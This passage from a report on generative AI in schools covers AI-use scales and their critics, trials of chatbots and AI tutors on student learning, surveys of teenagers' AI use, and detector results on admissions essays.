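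| 5. AI Exploration | Agree with me on a new way to use AI to test your argument, then report what you learned. | "I set up a chatbot to play a sceptical school board member and revised my case after it raised costs. My prompts are attached." | Presenting the chatbot's replies as the views of real people |

The Level 2 instruction is stricter than the scale's wording. The scale does not explicitly ban AI-written sentences from the finished essay, so a teacher who wants that limit has to state it.

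The five versions also measure different skills. Levels 1 and 2 can show whether a student can write persuasively, if the student follows the rule. Level 3 puts more weight on revision. At Level 4 the essay is weak evidence of the student's writing ability, so the teacher has to base most of the marks on the commentary. Levels 4 and 5 are probably a poor choice for most ninth-graders who are still learning to build an argument. Bethlehem Schools says its highest level is unsuitable for novices because students need enough subject knowledge to avoid relying too heavily on AI.

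Teachers can learn very little from a vaguely worded disclosure. Arlington Public Schools' *APS Acceptable Levels of AI Use* (2025) gives students a model sentence for its highest level: "I used AI in creative or technical ways to explore new possibilities." A student could truthfully write this about almost any use of AI.

Even a well-designed form depends on students filling it in honestly. In *Wording Matters* (2026), a study of how teachers and students understand AI policies, some students preferred to hide their AI use when they thought admitting it could affect their grades. Stigma also discouraged them from disclosing it. One student contrasted this with an instructor who encouraged AI use and asked only for attribution, which made disclosure routine. The study doesn't measure how many students conceal their use, but it suggests that a teacher who permits AI should not lower the mark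 of a student who admits to using it as the assignment allowed.

### The "Talk is cheap" objection

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that traffic lights and similar schemes concentrate on communicating rules when the assessment itself needs to change. They distinguish discursive changes, which alter only what a teacher tells students, from structural changes, which alter the task. Their plain-language article, which the news site Stuff republished, gives the example of a take-home essay. Telling students that they may use AI only for editing is a discursive change, while replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks, in which the teacher watches the work develop, is a structural one.

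The success of a discursive change depends "entirely on student awareness, understanding, and voluntary compliance", according to a definition quoted by Duke Kunshan University's teaching centre. If some students comply and others don't, their essays no longer measure the same thing, and the teacher may not be able to tell who complied.

If students write the essay on school start times at home, they have access to the same chatbot at Levels 2, 3 and 4, so labelling the assignment with a level does not make it harder for them to exceed the AI use it allows. A student at Level 2 can have the chatbot write the whole essay, then ask it for a plausible outline and a disclosure statement that admits only modest use.

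Corbin and colleagues also worry that schools spend time on such rules that they could spend redesigning assessments. Their paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often students ignore a label. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025), students surveyed at a selective American college said they would use AI less under more restrictive policies, which is some evidence that rules have an effect. But these were college students' stated intentions, and the survey also found gaps in what students knew about the rules.

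Furze, who co-wrote the scale, concedes much of the objection. In *five principles for rethinking assessment with gen ai* (2025), he agrees "entirely" that assessment needs structural change, but wants communication with students to be a priority too, because students are asking teachers to set boundaries and explain them. In *How (not) to use the AIAS* (2025), he says that a school with only "a colourful piece of paper and a hopeful expectation" does not have a secure assessment. He and his co-authors tell teachers to choose a level and then redesign the instructions, the evidence students submit and the marking criteria to fit it.

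Perkins and colleagues had already answered a similar criticism from Danny Liu and Adam Bridgeman at the University of Sydney, who proposed sorting all assessments into two "lanes", one secured and one open to AI, with no workable middle ground. Perkins and colleagues accepted that teachers cannot control AI use in unsupervised work, and even that a strict line between planning and writing may be technically impossible, but they defended the middle levels as a clearer basis for conversation than two broad categories.

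Both sides therefore agree that a label cannot make a take-home grade trustworthy, and disagree mainly about whether it is still useful. Carrigan (2026) argues that it is, because clear expectations help norms develop and let schools write more precise misconduct rules. That is a good reason to tell students the rules, as the Manassas dispute showed, but a Level 2 label on an essay written at home does not prove that the student wrote it.

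Schools can also combine the two approaches more easily than universities can. In *Beyond Scales* (2026), Furze quotes the education researcher Jason Lodge, who points out that schools have small classes and a lot of contact time. A ninth-grade teacher could let students plan with the chatbot on Monday and have them write in class on Tuesday, with only the outline in front of them. The teacher can then largely enforce the Level 2 rule for the writing.

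Another problem, according to Furze, is that some schools have used the two-lane model to justify more high-stakes exams. Lodge thinks that scales and traffic lights are too crude for people who use several AI tools at once for several tasks. Furze agrees that AI use is heading that way, but says that most teachers and students do not work like that yet.

### Results from a university that adopted the scale

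The main measured results come from a university. No primary or secondary school appears to have published a comparable count of misconduct before and after adopting a scale. Some districts use one, including Saskatoon Public Schools, whose version Furze describes in *A Case Study of AI in Assessment*. Their use shows that educators find the design adaptable, but not that it changes what students do.

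*The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (Furze, Perkins and colleagues, 2024) is a study of British University Vietnam, a private university with about 2,500 students. The university banned generative AI in written work in January 2023 and introduced the first version of the scale that October.

| Semester starting | AI-related misconduct cases | Assignments submitted | Share of assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
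| January 2023 | 112 | 1,722 | 6.50% |
| April 2023 | 86 | 5,255 | 1.64% |
| July 2023 | 4 | 1,576 | 0.25% |
| October 2023 (scale begins) | 0 | 3,996 | 0.00% |
| January 2024 | 4 | 4,159 | 0.10% |

Nearly all of the fall came before the scale began. Furze and colleagues think students had become more aware of the penalties. Some misuse may also have gone undetected, as with England's low count of AI cases.

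The October change is hard to interpret too. The new policy allowed some uses of AI that had been offences, and it let staff lower a mark for misuse without reporting a case. Both would reduce the count even if students behaved as before.

Average grades were 5.9% higher than in the same semester a year earlier, and the module pass rate rose by 33.3%. These results are weak evidence of learning, because a student who is allowed to use AI can hand in a better essay without improving as a writer.

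The study had no control group, and Furze and colleagues acknowledge that crediting the scale with the decrease "remains speculative". Yet *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, by three of the same authors, cites the pilot as having demonstrated that the scale improves student outcomes and reduces misconduct. The pilot doesn't support such a strong claim, and it isn't enough reason for a school to expect that adopting the scale will reduce cheating.

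### Rules that differ between classrooms

Students have several teachers, whose rules on AI may differ, sometimes for good reason. A language teacher may ban AI translation while a history teacher allows it for reading a source, because their students are learning different skills. TeachAI recommends that teachers who allow AI on some assignments explain why they don't allow it on others. The explanation should help students understand rules that otherwise look arbitrary.

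Variation in vocabulary has no such justification. "Level 1" means no AI in Baltimore but brainstorming with AI in Bethlehem. If teachers within one school invent their own scales, students have to switch between them several times a day. *Generative AI Acceptable Use Scale* (Moser, 2025) describes a simple remedy from the Knox County school system, where teachers in grades 9 to 12 are all supposed to use the same scale across subjects and campuses. Teachers can still choose different levels for different assignments, but the labels keep the same meaning.

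Only about one in three American middle and high school students told the research organisation RAND that their school had a schoolwide rule on AI for homework, according to K-12 Dive. In *Wording Matters*, students who lacked clear guidance often drew their own line between copying AI text and using AI as a tool while keeping ownership of the work. That distinction is reasonable, but it may not match what their teacher intended.

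Consequences for misuse also vary. Baltimore lets teachers decide how to respond within the district's existing integrity policy. Lee Krempel, who teaches twelfth-grade English there, lets students redo an essay, while a colleague gives a zero. Classes may have different rules on AI use because they teach different skills, but it is much harder to explain why one student should get to redo the work and another should get a zero for the same offence. A common scale doesn't solve this unless the school also agrees on the consequences of a breach.

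### What teachers need to learn

Teachers can't set a sensible limit on a tool they have never used. Furze found that many lacked the time or inclination to try even the common chatbots, and that those he worked with were often shocked by what the tools could do in mathematics, coding and language. Training should therefore include time for teachers to run their own assignments through a current chatbot at each level of AI use they might allow. A teacher who sees it produce a good essay, a believable outline and a disclosure statement within a few minutes will quickly understand the objection in "Talk is cheap".

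Furze and his co-authors want teachers trained in assessment design as well as in the tool itself, so that teachers can change the marking criteria and the evidence they collect along with the label. The Southern Regional Education Board's *Guidance for the Use of AI in the K-12 Classroom* (2025) similarly pairs an appendix on AI literacy for educators with advice on setting more demanding tasks. Teachers also need practice in explaining limits to students and in responding when they suspect that someone has broken one. When ChatGPT first appeared, Krempel sometimes used AI detectors to start conversations about suspected misuse, and he now regrets it.

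British University Vietnam briefed its staff on the scale and released assessments to students only once they complied with the new policy. Few school teachers have anyone to check the homework they set, so they depend more on their own training. Baltimore City Public Schools held sessions on AI ethics and classroom use in the week before term, and it also offers staff an online course on its guidance. The sessions were optional, so the teachers least interested in AI could skip them, even though they would still have to choose a level for the next essay they assign.

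## Experiments on whether AI helps or harms learning

Better work done with AI is weak evidence of learning, so researchers distinguish performance (how well students do while they have AI) from learning (what they can do later without it). Measuring learning requires a test without AI, preferably some days later.

Most of these experiments report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, which is a large gain for a school programme. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the average effect of human tutoring programmes at about 0.3 SD and the usual effect of maths practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

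### The Turkish maths experiment

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. About 1,000 high school students in Türkiye took part in four 90-minute maths sessions over a semester. They practised problems and then took an exam on the same topic without AI.

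One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints that teachers had designed, without revealing the answer. A control group practised without AI. The public broadcaster KQED reported how many practice problems each group solved correctly.

| Group | Practice, compared with control | Exam without AI, compared with control |
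|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more correct answers | 17% lower scores |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more correct answers | About the same |

For every 10 practice problems that the control students got right, the GPT Base students got about 15 and the GPT Tutor students about 23. A teacher looking only at practice would have judged both chatbots successful. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, but its students still did no better on the exam than the control group.

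The experiment shows that a chatbot's design can matter a great deal, but not which part of the design mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and drew on the teachers' knowledge of the topic.

### The Stanford review of 1,686 papers

Many more trials have come out since then. In Stanford SCALE's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for those that could test cause and effect. Of the 1,686 papers in their collection at the end of June 2026, 52 met their standard. Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) covered the review for Education Week in November.

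Many of the other 1,634 papers were surveys, descriptions or reviews that were not designed to measure an effect. The papers added since the previous edition give a fairer figure: 201 were randomised trials or comparison studies, and 32 of these passed, or about one in six. A language model did most of the first screening, so the team may have missed some good studies, and most of the papers in the collection are preprints. Even so, a short list of sound studies is probably a better guide than an average of everything. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reported on a different review, which found that recent meta-analyses favourable to AI were fatally flawed.

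Walker and colleagues found that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when it produces their work for them, though neither use improved learning consistently. Meltzer (2026) opened her Chalkbeat article, *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time*, by saying that most AI tools don't help students learn, which is blunter than the review itself. Several tools did help, but similar tools in other trials did not, and nobody can yet say why.

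One of the team's earlier conclusions now has weaker support. The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) drew on only 20 papers, whose results favoured chatbots with teaching safeguards over general-purpose ones. The November edition adds an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Students whose chatbot immediately gave the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Fütterer and colleagues gave 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 either standard ChatGPT or a version with added prompts about learning strategies, and found no difference in how much the two groups learned. The content of the Turkish teachers' hints may therefore have mattered more than holding back answers.

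### Why the same kind of chatbot helps in one study and harms in another

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got nearly the opposite result to the Turkish experiment with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly assigned students to a room where AI was allowed, with a ChatGPT account already open, or to one where it was forbidden. All the students then took a test, and a week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

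The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) above the control group's average of 56.3% on the first test. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) above the control average of 50%. Graders also rated their second essays 0.24 SD higher, but this result is less certain because Walker and colleagues recorded no gain in overall quality when they reviewed the experiment.

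Contractor and Reyes then used the chat logs to see how students had used the chatbot. Of those who used AI, about 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. The students who had it do the work handed in better first essays than the control group, but their advantage was gone a week later. This pattern fits the Stanford review's main conclusion but is weak evidence for it. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who had it do the work may have been less interested to begin with. And if about half the students had access and 70% of those used it, the 9% amounts to only about seven people.

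The time limit may explain much of the contrast with Türkiye. Students in the American experiment had to stay for most of the hour, and their payment depended partly on their results, so they had little to gain from using the chatbot to finish early. With homework, students can spend the time they save on something else. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025), which the Stanford review summarises, Brazilian undergraduates spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation with ChatGPT, while those using traditional sources spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group also did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Students who spend less time on the work can easily learn less, even from a chatbot that explains things well.

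Rismanchian and colleagues found signs of the same thing in 3.2 million records from the maths platform ALEKS. After ChatGPT came out, older students working unsupervised spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. When they later worked under supervision, their odds of answering the easily pasted problems correctly had fallen by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The study isn't randomised, but the graph problems provide a reasonable comparison, because a general decline in maths should have affected both kinds of problem.

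School students may also need to work actively with what they read in order to learn from it. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages by taking notes, using a chatbot, or doing both. Students understood and remembered more when they took notes, with or without the chatbot, than when they used only the chatbot. They nevertheless preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, so students' enthusiasm for a tool is poor evidence that it helps them learn.

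### Trials with an educator involved

*Tutor CoPilot* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, tested an AI that suggested replies to human tutors while they taught maths. Students did not use the AI themselves. The two-month trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 students from American schools with many low-income families. Students whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic than students whose tutors did not. Less experienced and lower-rated tutors benefited most.

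The tool cost only about $20 per tutor a year, but its effect on wider achievement is probably small. A rough calculation in the paper puts a full year's benefit at 0.024 SD on a standard maths test, less than a tenth of the average effect of tutoring itself.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, which covered 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools over seven weeks. When a student's wrong answer suggested a misconception, the platform either showed a prewritten hint or opened a text chat. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats. In the others, LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, drafted them, and one of 17 human tutors checked each draft before the student saw it.

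Students did at least as well with LearnLM's drafts as with human tutors alone, and they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve problems on the next topic. This is encouraging evidence for supervised use, but no student chatted with LearnLM unsupervised. Oreopoulos and Low also note that the platform presented the tutor to students as human. Students who know they are talking to a chatbot might not bother to answer its messages.

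The World Bank's trial in Nigeria was much closer to an ordinary lesson. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*) ran a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, where teachers guided students in using Microsoft Copilot, a GPT-4 chatbot, to study English. According to allAfrica, 800 students in their first year of senior secondary school attended in June and July 2024. They finished 0.31 standard deviations ahead of a comparison group that did not attend.

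The students who used the chatbot had also received extra lessons, a teacher's attention after school, and time on a computer. The comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the chatbot, and an after-school English club without AI might have produced some of the gain. Another problem is that the test covered knowledge of AI and digital skills as well as English, and students who had just spent six weeks with a chatbot had an obvious advantage on those parts.

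The World Bank's *People-centered AI in education* equates the students' gain over six weeks with 1.5 to 2 years of typical schooling. Conversions like this divide an effect by what students usually learn in a year, which is very little in many poor school systems. The figure does not mean that the students covered two years of the syllabus.

A teacher's involvement does not guarantee a good result either. In a semester-long trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12 in Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues gave some teachers a GPT-4o chatbot for planning, assessment and feedback, while the others taught as usual. Exam scores didn't change on average, but students' motivation and confidence fell, and scores declined among students of the weaker teachers. According to Walker and colleagues, the teachers mostly used the chatbot to generate teaching materials, which they barely revised.

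### Two years with an AI tutor in Tennessee

The longest trial of an AI tutor in ordinary public schools covers the two school years from 2024 to 2026. Oreopoulos and Low worked with 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students there who are below grade level in maths already attend a short daily small-group remedial session led by a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a free practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not supply answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included practice software without an AI tutor.

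Scores in the chosen grades rose by about 0.06 SD per school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year. These averages include students who left the remedial sessions as they improved. The estimated gain for a student who took part for the whole second year is 0.14 SD, the figure Khan Academy's founder prefers (Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). This is a reasonable estimate of the effect of full participation, but a district deciding whether to adopt the programme should plan on the smaller averages, because some of its students will also move in and out of the sessions.

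We can learn little about AI from either figure, because earlier estimates for Khan Academy practice without the tutor imply about the same gain per hour. The message records show limited use of the tutor, which may explain the similarity. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on a suggested prompt. About one in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

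These students could open a free tutor with one click, in a supervised room, during time set aside for maths. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for a keen student who wants to use it, but most students aren't in that position. Khan Academy has since changed Khanmigo to start automatically during practice. The full redesign came too late for the trial, so its effect on learning is unknown.

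A second experiment in the same county tested the effect of the AI separately from that of the practice software. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 7,000 middle-school students the same maths program, with or without AI help. They also varied whether students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on. The AI made students more likely to correct a mistake on their next try, but it slowed them down, so they completed fewer questions. A week later the students with AI help had learned no more overall than those without it.

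Students who had both the AI and the three-in-a-row rule did somewhat better on one exercise they had practised. Oreopoulos and colleagues conclude that an AI tutor's value depends on a structure that makes students work through their mistakes. That is plausible, but the gain was only marginally significant and did not extend to the broader test.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung and colleagues, 2026) also varied just one feature of a program. In this five-month trial, 770 Taiwanese high school students learned Python programming with the same GPT-4o tutor. For one group, the program chose each student's next problem based on how they had been working, while the other group went from easy problems to hard ones. Choosing problems for each student raised scores on a test taken without AI by 0.15 SD, with larger gains for beginners. This is good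 evidence about the order of practice problems, but the trial did not test whether the tutor was better than no tutor, because every student had it.

### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Students talked to the AI far more when teachers built it into the lesson. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes across 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons. This mode of the Gemini chatbot asks questions and gives few direct answers.

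The teacher began each lesson by explaining its objectives. Students then worked in pairs with Gemini, starting from prompts the teacher had prepared. Afterwards the teacher led a class discussion and summed up the main points. This routine resembles the planning steps American guidance recommends. Teachers in the other classes had the same training but taught as usual, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups.

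The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more on tests that an outside organisation wrote and administered. They averaged about 15 hours with the chatbot, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, and only about 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get answers. These figures are remarkable compared with Tennessee's, but tablets and chatbots were probably more of a novelty in Sierra Leone, and eight weeks is too short for the novelty to wear off.

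The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations (SD), or from almost nothing to more than most human tutoring achieves. Stronger students gained more. If the reported trend holds across the range, a student who started one SD below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD. Google & Fab AI acknowledge that this widens achievement gaps and say they want to narrow them.

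They also attribute the result to the whole approach, including pair work, teachers' planning and class discussion. No classes in the trial followed the same four steps with a worksheet in place of Gemini. So schools can conclude that this way of teaching with AI worked better than ordinary lessons in these schools, but not that the AI caused the improvement.

A smaller British trial, reported in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), compared the AI tutor Medly with students' usual revision for GCSE science, which English students take at about 16. Students with access to Medly gained about a third of a standard deviation. But many dropped out before the end, the follow-up was short, and the test closely matched the curriculum that the tutor covers. The paper presents the result as provisional.

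### A trial in 19 universities

The most ambitious trial of teacher-led AI so far, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students in 55 university classes in applied subjects such as statistics and data analytics. It ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026.

In one experiment, researchers asked instructors to design whatever use of AI they thought would help their own students, and gave them technical support. Some built coaches that asked questions before giving answers, or tutors that generated exam practice. Others had students interview simulated clients. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term, then compared how exam results had changed from earlier years in each group. Students took the exams without AI, and most of the exams were supervised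 and on paper.

Students in the AI classes improved by 0.32 SD, or by 0.26 SD when each class counts equally. Both estimates have wide margins of error, with lower ends close to zero. Course evaluations and measures of engagement did not change. The trial ran for full terms, used real exams and covered many courses, which avoids several weaknesses of earlier trials.

Li and colleagues argue that the results were better than in earlier studies because instructors, who know their students, designed the AI. Their trial doesn't test that explanation, because no class received a ready-made chatbot for comparison. The evidence comes instead from comparing the trial with studies of other tools in other places. Instructors who spend weeks designing something for their course may also teach the course with more care. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best, so a school wouldn't know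 which to copy. The school would also need teachers with the time to build such tools and researchers to help them.

### Writing classes

Most of this research covers maths and programming, although worries about AI in schools are mainly about essays. The trials in writing classes mostly test AI feedback on work that students write themselves.

In one of the trials in the Stanford review, Meyer and colleagues (2026) had 391 German students in grades 10 and 11 draft an essay in English. Some received comments from teachers and others from GPT-4. The groups' revised essays were about equally good, and so was their next piece of writing. Students found immediate AI comments more useful and motivating, but did not spend longer revising or change more of their text. The result suggests that teachers could hand over some of the commenting to AI without much loss. It does not show that either kind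 of feedback improved students' writing, because every student received one or the other.

Ferman and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger trial that did include students without feedback, following about 19,000 public school students in Brazil for an academic year. Automated comments on practice essays raised students' essay scores, and adding human graders did not raise them further. The software predates ChatGPT, but the trial is still one of the few to compare the same tool with and without extra human help.

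In an American economics course, Lu and colleagues gave teaching assistants AI suggestions for their comments on essays. Students who received these comments handed in stronger revisions but did not score significantly higher on a later test, so the trial found no clear sign that they learned more.

For younger students, the main evidence comes from two studies of Coursemojo, a program that asks sixth-graders questions about what they read and gives feedback on their written answers. Schechter and colleagues (2025) found that students who used it scored about 8 points higher on the state English test in Tennessee and 10.5 points higher on the one in Texas. The Texas students who used it did no better on a separate national test. The program was not randomly assigned, so the schools that used it may have differed in other ways.

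No trial in the review tests whether writing essays at home with a chatbot for a term, rather than without one, changes how well school students then write on their own. Such a trial would be the most useful one for a school choosing a homework rule.

### What the trials leave open

The length of a trial matters because the harm people worry about is gradual. A student who asks AI for outlines could do well on a test next week but be unable to plan an essay after three years. Most of the follow-up tests without AI came within about a week, and the 45-day delay in Barcaui's experiment is unusually long. The evidence therefore cannot rule out slow losses, and Walker and colleagues say it does not yet show whether AI can produce lasting gains.

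Most results also come from models that are now far out of date. Kreijkes and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and the Turkish experiment used GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes when they explain a topic, which should help students who want to understand it. Better explanations would have done little for the students in Tennessee, though, because they rarely asked for one. Newer models are also better at doing the whole assignment, which makes it more tempting for students to let them. The old results could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about newer models.

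*StudentBench* (2026) addresses this problem by adding new models to an ongoing experiment. It randomly assigns people to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and finds equal gains from AI and human tutors on material from the GRE, an admissions test for postgraduate study. A similar experiment in schools would be useful, because a twelve-year-old in a remedial maths session is likely to behave differently from someone preparing for the GRE.

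No trial on the Stanford review's list randomly assigned children below sixth grade to use a chatbot themselves, so there is no direct evidence on the early grades to inform the debate over the moratoriums.

How much a teacher's involvement matters is also uncertain. Langreo (2026) reported in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that emerging research suggests a human tutor's involvement is a key factor in whether AI-assisted tutoring works. Results do look better on the whole in trials with educators than in those without. But the trials also differ in country, subject, age and software, and no trial on the Stanford list gives the same chatbot to two groups of school students and has a teacher direct only one of them.

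The closest test of what adults add by organising students' practice used Khan Academy in India, not an AI tutor. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) describes a programme that protected weekly practice time, supervised students in class and monitored their progress. Practice rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. By contrast, Oreopoulos and Low report that when Robinson and colleagues assigned human tutors to encourage children in American elementary schools to use a literacy platform, use increased but achievement did not. Adults can get students to spend more time with a program, but whether students learn more also depends on what they do in that time.

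## What surveys and usage records show about students and teachers

Researchers decided who got AI in the learning trials, but most American teenagers already use it for schoolwork outside them. Schools know this mainly from surveys. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used AI tools for schoolwork. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the survey in April and May 2026.

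### How many students use AI for schoolwork

Earlier surveys gave lower figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025, and *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) covers a RAND survey from December 2025. The oldest of the four figures below comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*.

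| Survey | When | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | April–May 2026 | 1,017 teenagers aged 13–17 | Using AI tools for schoolwork | 70% |
| RAND | December 2025 | Middle and high school students | Using AI for homework | 46% (middle), 60% (high) |
| Pew Research Center | September–October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Ever using a chatbot for help with schoolwork | 54% |
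| Center for Democracy & Technology | 2024–25 school year | Students | Using AI for school-related reasons | 50% |

Some of the increase is real. Between May and December 2025, the share in RAND's surveys rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers and from 49% to 60% among high schoolers. But the surveys also asked about different things. Pew asked only about chatbots, while Common Sense Media counted any website or app that imitates human intelligence to solve problems or produce content. That includes writing assistants such as Grammarly, which some students may not think of as AI.

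The organisations behind the surveys have their own interests. Common Sense Media campaigns on children's technology and runs an institute that tests AI products. The Gates Foundation supported RAND's survey, according to eSchool News (2026). Neither fact is a reason to doubt the headline numbers, which are broadly consistent with Pew's.

Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 68% told Common Sense Media that they used general-purpose products like ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 14% used a tutor such as Khanmigo. The trials of carefully designed tutors therefore cover a kind of AI that few students choose for themselves.

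Teenagers in Pew's survey most often used chatbots for help with researching a topic (48%) or solving a maths problem (43%), and 35% had used one to edit their own writing. Teenagers don't usually turn to AI first. When Common Sense Media asked what they did first when stuck, 26% said they asked a teacher or parent and 25% tried to work it out alone. Only 10% opened an AI tool, and another 12% ran a web search that came with an AI summary.

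### From using AI to handing in its answers

A student who asks a chatbot to explain photosynthesis and a student who has it write the lab report both count as using AI for school. To separate them, Common Sense Media asked the users how they used AI and let them choose several answers. The last column below converts the results into shares of all teenagers, which are not given in the survey report.

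| Way of using AI for schoolwork | Share of AI users | Approximate share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Getting ideas or working out how to start | 45% | 32% |
| Checking a finished answer | 43% | 30% |
| Getting an answer, then fixing or improving it | 35% | 25% |
| Getting an answer, then rewriting it "to sound like me" | 31% | 22% |
| Getting an answer and using it as it is | 25% | 18% |

Seventy percent of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, but fewer than one in five say they use its answers unchanged. Even that figure doesn't measure cheating, because the answer might be one line of a maths exercise, the teacher might have allowed it, and the student might have done it once or every night. Rewriting an answer in one's own style could well be the worse offence, since a student who does so on an assignment that bans AI is probably trying to hide its source.

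Pew asked teenagers how much of their schoolwork they did with a chatbot's help. One in ten said all or most, 21% said some and 23% said a little. "Help" could mean anything from an explanation to a complete essay. The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) pointed out that Pew did not ask whether students had chatbots write their assignments.

If a survey asked students directly whether they had cheated, some who had copied answers from AI could truthfully say no, because students define cheating narrowly. In RAND's survey, which included college students, 45% said that using AI to get homework answers was cheating. According to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*, 80% said it was not cheating to use AI to understand an assignment, 72% said the same about brainstorming and 67% about looking up facts.

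Students are more willing to describe cheating by others than their own. In Pew's survey, 59% thought that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, as did 76% of those who used chatbots for schoolwork themselves. These figures measure students' perceptions rather than the share who cheat, because thirty classmates can all know about the same two offenders and each report that cheating happens often.

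Before 2025, the best-known evidence suggested that ChatGPT had not increased cheating overall. Victor Lee, Denise Pope and other Stanford researchers surveyed American high school students before and after its release. Some 60% to 70% had long admitted to at least one form of cheating in the previous month, and that share barely changed in 2023. The result is now dated because students use AI much more and the models are far better, and newer surveys can't update it because they don't repeat the question. The total could also have stayed stable while the method changed, if students who once copied from a friend now copy from a chatbot.

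To judge how many flagged students are innocent, a school that uses an AI detector needs to know the base rate, which is the share of submitted work that is AI-written. None of these surveys provides it. The 70% figure is certainly too high, and the 18% figure counts students rather than pieces of work.

### What usage records add

Usage records don't depend on students' memory or honesty, though they usually cover only one product. The Tennessee records show that a student who "uses AI" may use it very little. The ALEKS records, by contrast, suggest that many older students pasted maths problems into a chatbot. The owner of ALEKS has a commercial interest in showing that students who bypass its exercises learn less, but the weaker results under supervision make the finding more credible.

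Neither set of records covers essays. The best behavioural evidence on writing comes from adults applying to university.

### AI writing in admissions essays

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications made from 2020 to 2025 to a master's programme in public policy at an American university. ChatGPT appeared one day before the 2022 deadline, so it could not have had much influence on essays from the first three years. Each applicant wrote at least five essays, mostly of 250 to 500 words, and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help. From 2023 the statement explicitly ruled out generative AI.

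The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. They counted an essay as AI-written only when GPTZero classed it that way with high confidence. This category includes drafts that a person wrote and AI then rewrote, so the classification doesn't show that the ideas came from a chatbot.

The older essays provided a test for false positives, since almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write them. GPTZero flagged between 0.1% and 0.3% of them, depending on the year. Because each applicant wrote several essays, the chance of having at least one wrongly flagged was higher, at 0.8% on average.

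| Year of application | Applicants with at least one flagged essay | Essays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 21.9% |
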